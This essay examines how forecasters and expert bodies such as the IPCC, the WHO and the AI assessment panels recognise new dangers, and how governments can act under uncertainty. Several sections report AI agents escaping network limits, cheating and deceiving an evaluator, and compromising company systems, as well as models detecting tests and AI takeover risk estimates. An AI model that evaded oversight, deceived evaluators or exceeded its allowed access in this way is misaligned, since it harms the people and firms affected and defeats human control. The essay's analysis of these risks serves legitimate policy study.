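Some famous predictions failed because AI progressed more slowly than expected, or because people were slow to use it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025. That year Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had meant only the reading of images, which is just part of a radiologist's job, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

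Driverless cars were even later. Also in 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. At the end of 2024 they provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel's median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030. That would be a very fast rise, but still well short of a majority nine years after Zimmer's date.

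AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four failures were Hinton's prediction, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Amodei, Musk and Altman all run AI companies and benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

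### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. Results on all four XPT questions about AI exceeded their forecasts, and forecasters in the 2025 survey clearly underestimated results on two of five benchmarks and overestimated them on one. Forecasts of AI's use in the wider world were far too low for revenue and far too high for driverless cars.

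The choice of questions exaggerates the first pattern. A question with a deadline of 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if the answer is yes. Similarly, the olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so it would still be open if AI had not won one. Counting only settled questions therefore makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. A fairer method would compare the probability each forecaster gave for an event by a fixed date with whether it had happened by then, and would include events that had not.

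Benchmarks are also an unusual sample of tasks, because people design them so that a computer can score the answers, and companies train their models to do well on them. A forecaster who expected little change in tasks without clear scores could have been right about most work, even if every benchmark made the forecast look badly wrong.

The record is consistent with under-reaction but can't establish it. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But the test used on inflation forecasts requires the final forecast error, which nobody will know until human-level AI arrives. The AI Impacts surveys also reached different people each time. The panel is better evidence because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both rounds, and their forecasts of AI's impact rose on average. Another upward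 revision after the mathematics results of autumn 2026 would be weak evidence of under-reaction, because those results justified a revision.

### Forecasts of harm

Forecasters who are right about what AI can do may still be wrong about whether it will cause a disaster. Few forecasts of harm have reached the date when they can be checked. A study of about a million settled forecasts across prediction platforms found that probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

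The closest thing to a forecast of AI danger with a known outcome comes from the 2025 survey, in which respondents estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. According to Epoch AI, many had doubted that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it can rise without anyone being hurt.

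A good record on short-term questions also does not show whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast that year's developments about as accurately as people who expected it later.

Estimates of very small risks also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 research by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when it asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

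More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. The answer will help show which group understood AI progress better, but the questions about catastrophe will help much less. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and another gives it 0.01%, the absence of a catastrophe shifts the odds toward the second forecaster by only about 1%.

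## 2007 to 2026: how official scientific bodies judge new dangers

Nobody can yet check most forecasts of an AI catastrophe against events, so governments that want to know how worried to be usually turn to an expert body, an institution that issues collective judgements. The IMF is one, and before 2008 its staff hesitated to contradict the consensus. Scientific panels face similar pressures, and their members also have to agree on a text. Climate science and medicine offer some evidence of how much this slows the panels down.

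### Sea-level rise and "least drama"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments every six years or so. In 2001 it projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, and in 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The top of the range dropped by a third, although satellites had meanwhile shown glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica flowing faster into the sea.

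The two ranges cover slightly different periods and probabilities, but the main problem was that the 2007 range left out any further acceleration of glaciers. Ice sheets shrink by melting and by sliding into the sea. The models of 2007 could simulate melting but not sudden changes in glacier speed, so the IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing as it had from 1993 to 2003. The IPCC explained this in its summary, added that faster flow might raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres, and gave no upper limit for sea-level rise because scientists knew too little to set one. Readers who looked only at the range would have missed these caveats.

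Leaving out a process biases an estimate when scientists know whether the process would raise or lower it. If faster ice flow is equally likely to add nothing or 40 centimetres to sea level, the best single estimate of its contribution is 20 centimetres, but omitting it treats that contribution as zero.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that this was part of a pattern they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so they prefer the less alarming estimate. Their other main case was the loss of ozone over the Arctic. Sea-level measurements supported their argument. Rahmstorf and two colleagues had found in 2012 that the sea was rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with a central IPCC projection of 2.0. In 2013 the IPCC raised its projected range for sea-level rise to 26–82 centimetres,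 largely because it could now estimate ice flow.

The record on temperature is different. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the world warmed by about 0.2°C a decade. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 matched the observed warming once they allowed for actual emissions. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher, likewise wrote in a review for the fact-checking site Science Feedback that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. One volume of the IPCC's 2007 assessment even greatly overstated a danger, with the claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC withdrew in 2010.

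Brysse and colleagues chose cases that illustrated their thesis, so those cases can't show how common the bias toward understatement is. Their thesis holds up better for ice sheets than for temperature, probably because the models already handled warming fairly well. A panel that reports only what its models can simulate will understate whatever they leave out, so the bias comes from method as much as from timidity.

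### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 a new influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-level alert scale, and the top level required sustained outbreaks in two regions of the world. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Governments bought huge amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses, but only about six million people there were vaccinated.

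For most people the illness was mild. A 2012 study estimated that it killed around 280,000 people in its first year, a toll similar to that of seasonal influenza, although far more of the dead were under 65. Politicians in the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. Journalists working with the *British Medical Journal* found that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind the WHO's pandemic guidance. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. In 2011, a review chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of commercial influence, but criticized the secrecy and the lack of a consistent measure of severity.

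Whether this was a false alarm depends on what "pandemic" means. The WHO's scale measured how far a virus had spread, and this one did spread around the world. But many people took the word to mean a deadly outbreak, and until May 2009 the WHO's own website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. Because the WHO had fixed its trigger in advance and based it on spread, it could act within two months, before anyone could agree on how dangerous the virus was. But that trigger could not distinguish a mild pandemic from a severe one.

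### Airborne spread of COVID-19

Eleven years later the WHO was too slow. Guidance on infection control divided the particles people breathe out at a diameter of five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Larger particles, called droplets, were supposed to fall within a metre or two, while smaller ones, called aerosols, could float across a room. Most experts thought respiratory diseases such as influenza spread by droplets, so they advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands.

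Physics puts the boundary somewhere else. In still air, a small droplet falls a given height in:

time = (18 × viscosity of air × height) ÷ (density of the droplet × gravity × diameter²)

A droplet five micrometres wide takes about 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres to the floor. One ten times as wide falls a hundred times as fast but still takes about 20 seconds, long enough for a draught to carry it several metres. Katherine Randall, Linsey Marr and colleagues traced the history of the five-micrometre rule in 2021 and concluded that the figure probably came from tuberculosis research, where it described particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Later authors mistook it for the size at which particles stay in the air.

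In early April 2020 a group of 36 specialists in aerosols and air quality warned the WHO that the virus could spread through the air. In July two of them, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, published an appeal that 239 scientists supported. They cited a restaurant in Guangzhou, China, where a diner had apparently infected people at neighbouring tables without touching them, and called for better ventilation. The WHO changed its wording in stages:

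| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | COVID-19 is "not airborne" |
| 9 July 2020 | Spread by aerosols in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms cannot be ruled out |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay in the air or travel more than a metre, and infect people indoors |
| 23 December 2021 | The WHO's website calls the virus "airborne" |
| 18 April 2024 | New terminology for all such diseases abandons the five-micrometre boundary |

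Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022) describes the relief of the researchers who had pressed the WHO to use the word "airborne". According to Nogrady (2024), early advice had focused more on cleaning surfaces, washing hands and keeping apart than on masks and ventilation. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist until 2022, said in November 2022 that the organization should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier, based on the evidence it had.

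The WHO had some excuse in the spring of 2020. Few laboratories had managed to grow live virus from air samples. Each patient infected two or three others on average, compared with a dozen or more for measles, the standard example of an airborne disease. Hospitals were also short of the close-fitting masks that an airborne disease would have required. By the July appeal, though, an open-minded observer could have treated airborne spread as likely. Counting from that appeal, the excess lag was about ten months if it ended with the April 2021 statement, and about seventeen if it ended when the WHO used the word "airborne".

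Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told Nature that organizations like the WHO are slow to change their minds and then slow to tell people, because they fear losing credibility. The epidemiologist May Chu told Nature that the WHO is conservative because it wants to avoid publishing advice that later proves wrong. Both explanations rest on the assumption that admitting an error is more harmful for an organization than repeating it, as it is for a forecaster who stays near the consensus.

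If the WHO reacted too strongly in 2009 and too weakly in 2020, "least drama" can't be a fixed trait of expert bodies. In 2009 the WHO followed a trigger agreed beforehand, but in 2020 its advisers had to give up a rule they had taught for decades. Two cases can't prove that this difference in procedure explains the different reactions, and staff may also have become more cautious because of the criticism after 2009.

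### The bodies that assess AI

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. They have no such power over the two main international bodies that assess AI.

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government appointed the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and his team of 96 experts published the first edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

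The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more formal. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its preliminary report in July, about four months after its first meeting (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

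| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts; the chair leads a separate writing team | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| How it handles disagreement | The writers decide which comments to accept, and the text need not represent any contributor's views | Members affirm broad agreement but need not endorse every point |
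| How often it reports | Yearly, with shorter updates in between | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects |
| What evidence it uses | Published research on the most capable general-purpose AI, plus new scenarios and forecasts in 2026 | Existing research on non-military AI; one brief also used company disclosures and an outside investigation |

Neither formula shows how many experts doubted a particular finding. Bengio and colleagues mostly present disagreement as uncertainty. They write, for example, that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Few experts would object to that, but it gives a government little help in choosing between the possibilities. The forecasts added in 2026 are more useful, because readers can later score them against what happened.

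Both bodies report far more often than the IPCC, but their reports still fall behind AI progress. The chair had to add a last-minute note to the first edition because OpenAI announced much better test results from its o3 model after the writing ended. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By May, METR had measured an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, about six times as long.

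The two bodies also overlap. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and the panel cites that edition repeatedly. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### The UN panel's first test

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The introductory page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls this one of the clearest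 real-world warnings so far of how people might lose control of AI.

The panel published that brief on 21 September, about two months after the incident ended, which is very fast for an expert body. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), offered two readings of the incident. The default reading was that engineers had neglected basic security. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Better network security fixes the first problem but may only postpone the second.

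The panel's press release warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but the panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The IPCC had likewise given no upper limit for sea-level rise in 2007. This time, the experts added that their uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and complained that the selection from more than 2,600 candidates had not been transparent. American opposition could limit what the panel learns, since American companies build many of the leading models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that such bodies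 need governments to accept them as legitimate but also need to be free from government influence.

Consensus also has drawbacks. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose such interests when nominated, but the General Assembly did not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The allegation doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The WHO's experience after 2009 suggests that secrecy about such ties can damage an expert body even when a review later clears it.

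### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies explain their purpose by citing an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or act after the harm is done if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The severity of the dilemma depends on how much of the harm comes before the evidence. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and, if real, would cause damage of 100. A rule costs 5 and prevents whatever damage has not yet happened. Acting now costs 5 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting for clear evidence avoids that cost if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, the total loss from waiting is the early damage plus 5 for the rule.

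| Damage done before the evidence is clear | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 5 |

Waiting makes sense in the first row, but acting now is the better choice in the last row, even though the rule will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten and its supporters will then look like the WHO did in 2009.

Waiting also helps only if the evidence improves, and with AI it may not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. Evidence on viruses and Greenland's glaciers didn't have these problems, because a virus doesn't behave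 differently when tested and no company owned the glacier measurements.

### Evidence before rules, or rules to get evidence?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a search engine already gives, restricting the chatbot prevents little harm and loses its benefits. Their best argument is that a government can't design a good rule against a danger it doesn't understand, and may find a bad rule hard to repeal. Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor also argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can calibrate estimates of catastrophic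 risk from AI, because there are no past cases.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that the available evidence is biased in predictable ways. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on events that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded. (A shuttle with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 39% of the time.) The paper also shows that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

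Their strongest point depends on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register large models or report accidents. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process rules. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

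The argument from tobacco is weaker than it looks because it starts from dangers that proved real. It leaves out cases like 1964, when people were right to demand proof that automation was about to end private job growth. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* also questions whether industry-funded doubt was the central obstacle to climate policy, but it agrees that uncertainty about a serious danger is a reason to hedge. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't answer the argument about marginal risk.

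The two sides have since moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and nineteen co-authors wrote in *Science* that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both that article and the reply by Casper and colleagues. It proposes that NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, help establish what researchers agree on. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 safety report.

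California's laws moved in the same direction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. He then commissioned a report from experts including Bommasani and several of his co-authors, and they cited the tobacco industry's concealment of risks as a reason to require openness. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. The law consists almost entirely of process rules. People still disagree about how much proof a government should need before it forbids the release of a dangerous model.

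## What past delays predict for AI risk

A government that waits for experts to agree before acting on AI risk should know how such agreement usually comes about. The past episodes support five predictions, each of which future evidence could refute.

### Five predictions

Expert opinion on AI will probably move in jumps, after a data revision or a public event. Private forecasters raised their estimates of long-run productivity growth far more during 1999 than in the four years before. AI researchers moved their estimated date for machines outperforming people by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the survey after ChatGPT. Reputational herding is a likely mechanism, because a public event lets experts change their views together without the risk of being wrong alone. Companies may behave similarly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry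 it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after details emerged of how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But Federal Reserve policymakers lowered their long-run interest-rate forecasts in small steps over seven years, without any single event prompting the change. The prediction of jumps is wrong if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel keeps revising its forecasts by similar small amounts, even after a serious accident.

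People with detailed or private data should change their minds first, since they face less data lag and less noise. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that much of the data on how people use AI is proprietary, while government labour statistics come out late and rely on surveys that fewer people now answer. Erik Brynjolfsson's dashboard uses payroll records covering 4.6 million workers. According to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*, the dashboard shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the wider job market looks calm. Yet good data are not enough, since the Fed had most of the facts about mortgage finance before 2008. AI industry staff have also made much the same forecasts as economists on most of the panel's questions. If the staff prove no more accurate than the economists, private data matter less than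 this prediction assumes.

Experts will probably accept what AI can do before they accept the consequences. A benchmark gives a score within days, but AI's effects depend on a chain of further steps, which Lee says include costs, managers' beliefs and workers' willingness to use the tools. Some delay is therefore justified, but the prediction is that experts will wait longer than these steps justify. Daron Acemoglu may be an early example. He still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its promoters claim, but he told *The New York Times* that it "would be really disruptive" if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster. The prediction is wrong if experts who move to earlier dates for AI's abilities also substantially revise their forecasts of growth, unemployment and accidents in the same survey round.

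Once official estimates move, they will probably overshoot. Forecasts of productivity growth peaked in 2004, just before growth slowed, because forecasters had extrapolated from several good years. The updating rule does not overshoot a lasting change, so estimates will overshoot only if part of the change is temporary or forecasters overreact to a lucky run. The prediction is wrong if AI raises growth and official forecasts remain too low for the next ten years.

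Experts should also settle a dispute faster when the rival explanations predict different things. The old Phillips curve lost support faster than the old productivity trend because the events of 1970 contradicted it outright. The UN panel's two readings of the OpenAI incident also predict different things. If engineers merely neglected security, securing the networks should end such incidents. If training gives agents goals that they conceal, agents should keep deceiving evaluators even inside secure systems. Good incident records should therefore narrow the disagreement within a few years. If they don't, experts are disagreeing for some reason other than a lack of evidence.

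### Counting the false alarms

Most of these episodes are famous because the consensus was wrong, so judging experts by them makes experts look worse than they are. Suppose dissenters issue 100 warnings of a structural break and 10 are right. A historian who studies only those 10 will find that the consensus was late every time and will miss the 90 cases in which it was right.

Nobody has a complete list of warnings, so the share that were false alarms is unknown. Examples include Alvin Hansen's stagnation thesis, the automation scare of 1964 and the feared collapse of the dollar before 2008. There have been false alarms about AI too. Geoffrey Hinton now says that his forecast about radiologists was too early by a factor of about three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* Even a boom in both credit and asset prices, one of the better-tested warning signs, was followed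 by a financial crisis within three years only about 40% of the time. Hardly anyone writes about the cases where experts correctly said that nothing had changed.

The history therefore suggests that if AI causes a structural break or a catastrophe, most experts will probably have recognized the danger late. This does not make either outcome more likely. Suppose experts are calm before 90% of real disasters and in 95% of cases where no disaster is coming. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of disaster and learns that the experts are calm should lower it to 9.5%, so expert calm is slightly reassuring and should not be treated as a sign of danger. An alarm is more informative. With the same numbers, experts raise one before 10% of real disasters and in 5% of other cases, so an alarm should raise the probability from 10% to about 18%.

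### How AI differs from earlier cases

AI may change faster than anyone can publish and analyze statistics about it. The regime-switching model needed about two years to detect a shift in productivity growth. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as the panel's median forecast for 2026 implied, that length grows almost elevenfold in two years. By the time economists had confirmed the effect of one generation of models, companies would be using much more capable ones.

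Catastrophes also don't provide repeated data for experts to learn from. In nearly every earlier episode, events eventually changed the experts' minds, and they then had time to correct their policies. An irreversible loss of control over AI would change their minds too late. Near misses such as the Hugging Face incident can provide some of the missing evidence, but experts have to agree on what those incidents mean.

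Developers hold much of the evidence and have a commercial interest in how others read it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was true but suggested a figure further below two than the evidence supported. Outsiders can't easily correct for a company's interests, because it can gain both from claiming rapid progress, which attracts investors, and from claiming low risk, which discourages regulation.

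Models increasingly suspect when a situation is a test, which makes their results harder to interpret.

In most past cases few insiders warned the public, but some prominent people in AI are now warning loudly. Paul Christiano, who invented a method of training AI on human feedback, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. That November he began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and people would have no more power to stop them than an individual has to stop the American military. He put the risk for 2027 at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance that AI could be powerful enough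 to overthrow the government within a year.

Christiano's warning deserves more weight than one from somebody who has always expected disaster. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Hinton, asked about a 10% risk of human extinction, called it "a not unreasonable estimate". But the forecasters who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes in *The Wall Street Journal*'s surveys had worse records overall. Herding can also favour alarm, because once most of a researcher's colleagues are worried, it may become riskier to be the only calm one.

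Part of Christiano's forecast will be testable soon. A sceptic might give a 1% chance that an AI will be able to overthrow a government by November 2027, and a 1% chance that an AI takeover will happen in 2027. If no AI has that ability by then, the odds should shift towards the sceptic by a factor of about 1.5, which is modest evidence against Christiano's view of AI's abilities. If no takeover happens, that alone shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence against his view of the danger.

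### Acting before experts agree

A government can act on a danger without believing that it is probably real. Suppose that acting against an imaginary danger costs C, and that failing to act against a real one causes a preventable loss L, after deducting what the action would have cost. If the danger has probability p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of not acting is p × L. Acting is better once:

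p > C ÷ (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 49, the threshold is 2%. Say the government starts with a probability of 1%, and each new observation is 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each observation then multiplies the odds by 1.3. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and the probability rises as follows:

| Observations | Probability of danger | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
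|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| 18 | 53% | 0.47 | 26 |

Acting becomes worthwhile after three observations, but the danger does not become more likely than not until the eighteenth. If one observation arrives each quarter, a government that waits for even odds acts almost four years later than it should. The delay occurs because the government waits until the danger is probable, when a lower probability is enough to justify acting. It occurs even though nobody in this example is biased or slow to learn. Many of the economists who signed *We Must Act Now* avoided that mistake by calling for preparation without forecasting a transformation.

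One objection is that such a low threshold would justify acting on almost anything. If L is human extinction, someone could set it at a million times C and demand action at odds of one in a million. People can imagine any number of catastrophes that unlikely, and nobody can measure probabilities that small. Changing the format of the question once changed the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about 750,000.

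Part of the reply is that L is the loss a particular action would prevent, which is usually much less than the total damage. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of damage. A reporting rule might cost 0.1 and prevent a net loss of 10, so its threshold is about 1%. A long halt to AI development might cost 500 and prevent a net loss of 5,000, so its threshold is about 9%. Evidence that justifies the rule may fall far short of justifying the halt. An action can also make things worse, in which case no probability of danger justifies it. Christiano argues that companies should pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system. Someone who thinks a pause would mainly help less careful competitors might put L below zero, and would then reject the pause even if sure the danger was real.

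The formula already accounts for false alarms. If a government acts on 100 separate dangers that each have a 2% probability, about 98 turn out to be false alarms, and acting on them costs 98 in total. Acting on the two real ones prevents losses of 98, so the government breaks even. But if the true probabilities are 0.2%, the same policy costs almost 100 and prevents losses of about 10. So the objection is right that unreliable probabilities make low thresholds dangerous. A warning should count for more if it describes the steps that would lead to harm, as Raghuram Rajan's did when he explained how banks could run short of cash, and if some of those steps have already occurred.

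A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their demands for extreme action without enough evidence led to a backlash. As the head of Anthropic, he has an interest in which warnings sound sensible, but the WHO also lost credibility after 2009. If this damage raises C from 1 to 3, the threshold rises from 2% to about 6%. The government then acts after seven observations instead of three, still long before the probability reaches 50%.

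### What might shorten the delay

There is less evidence that the remedies for slow recognition work than their supporters suggest. Scenarios, which Ben Bernanke recommended to the Bank of England, let a committee prepare for something it does not expect. The Fed was studying several AI scenarios in November 2026, but nobody yet knows whether scenarios help a committee respond sooner. Most economists in the survey of 69 still forecast modest growth when asked to imagine rapid AI progress, so a scenario does not remove the methodological prior of the people who use it.

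In 2009, the WHO used a threshold for influenza that it had fixed in advance, which let it act quickly but did not account for severity. AI companies set similar thresholds for their own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

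Part of the difficulty is measurement. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the increase at 1.9 times. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but model improvement may not speed up as much, because a quickly prepared experiment may still have to wait for a training run. A rule that takes effect at a factor of two is hard to apply when the estimates vary this widely. A company could reduce the problem by acting whenever the plausible range includes the threshold, but it would also have more false alarms.

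Protecting dissent makes it easier to give a warning, but it doesn't make anyone act on the warning. Rajan gave his warning at the Fed's own conference, and the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks often dissented without foreseeing the crisis. Protection may matter more in AI, where staff know things that outsiders can't find out. A 2025 California law protects whistleblowers at the largest AI developers.

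Outside evaluators working inside the companies could directly reduce the data lag. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic still held a veto for a review published five days later under the earlier terms, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states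 that the company made no redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* make clear:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
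|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm anything learned from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

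Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement is most likely to deter employees who have something damaging to report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff.

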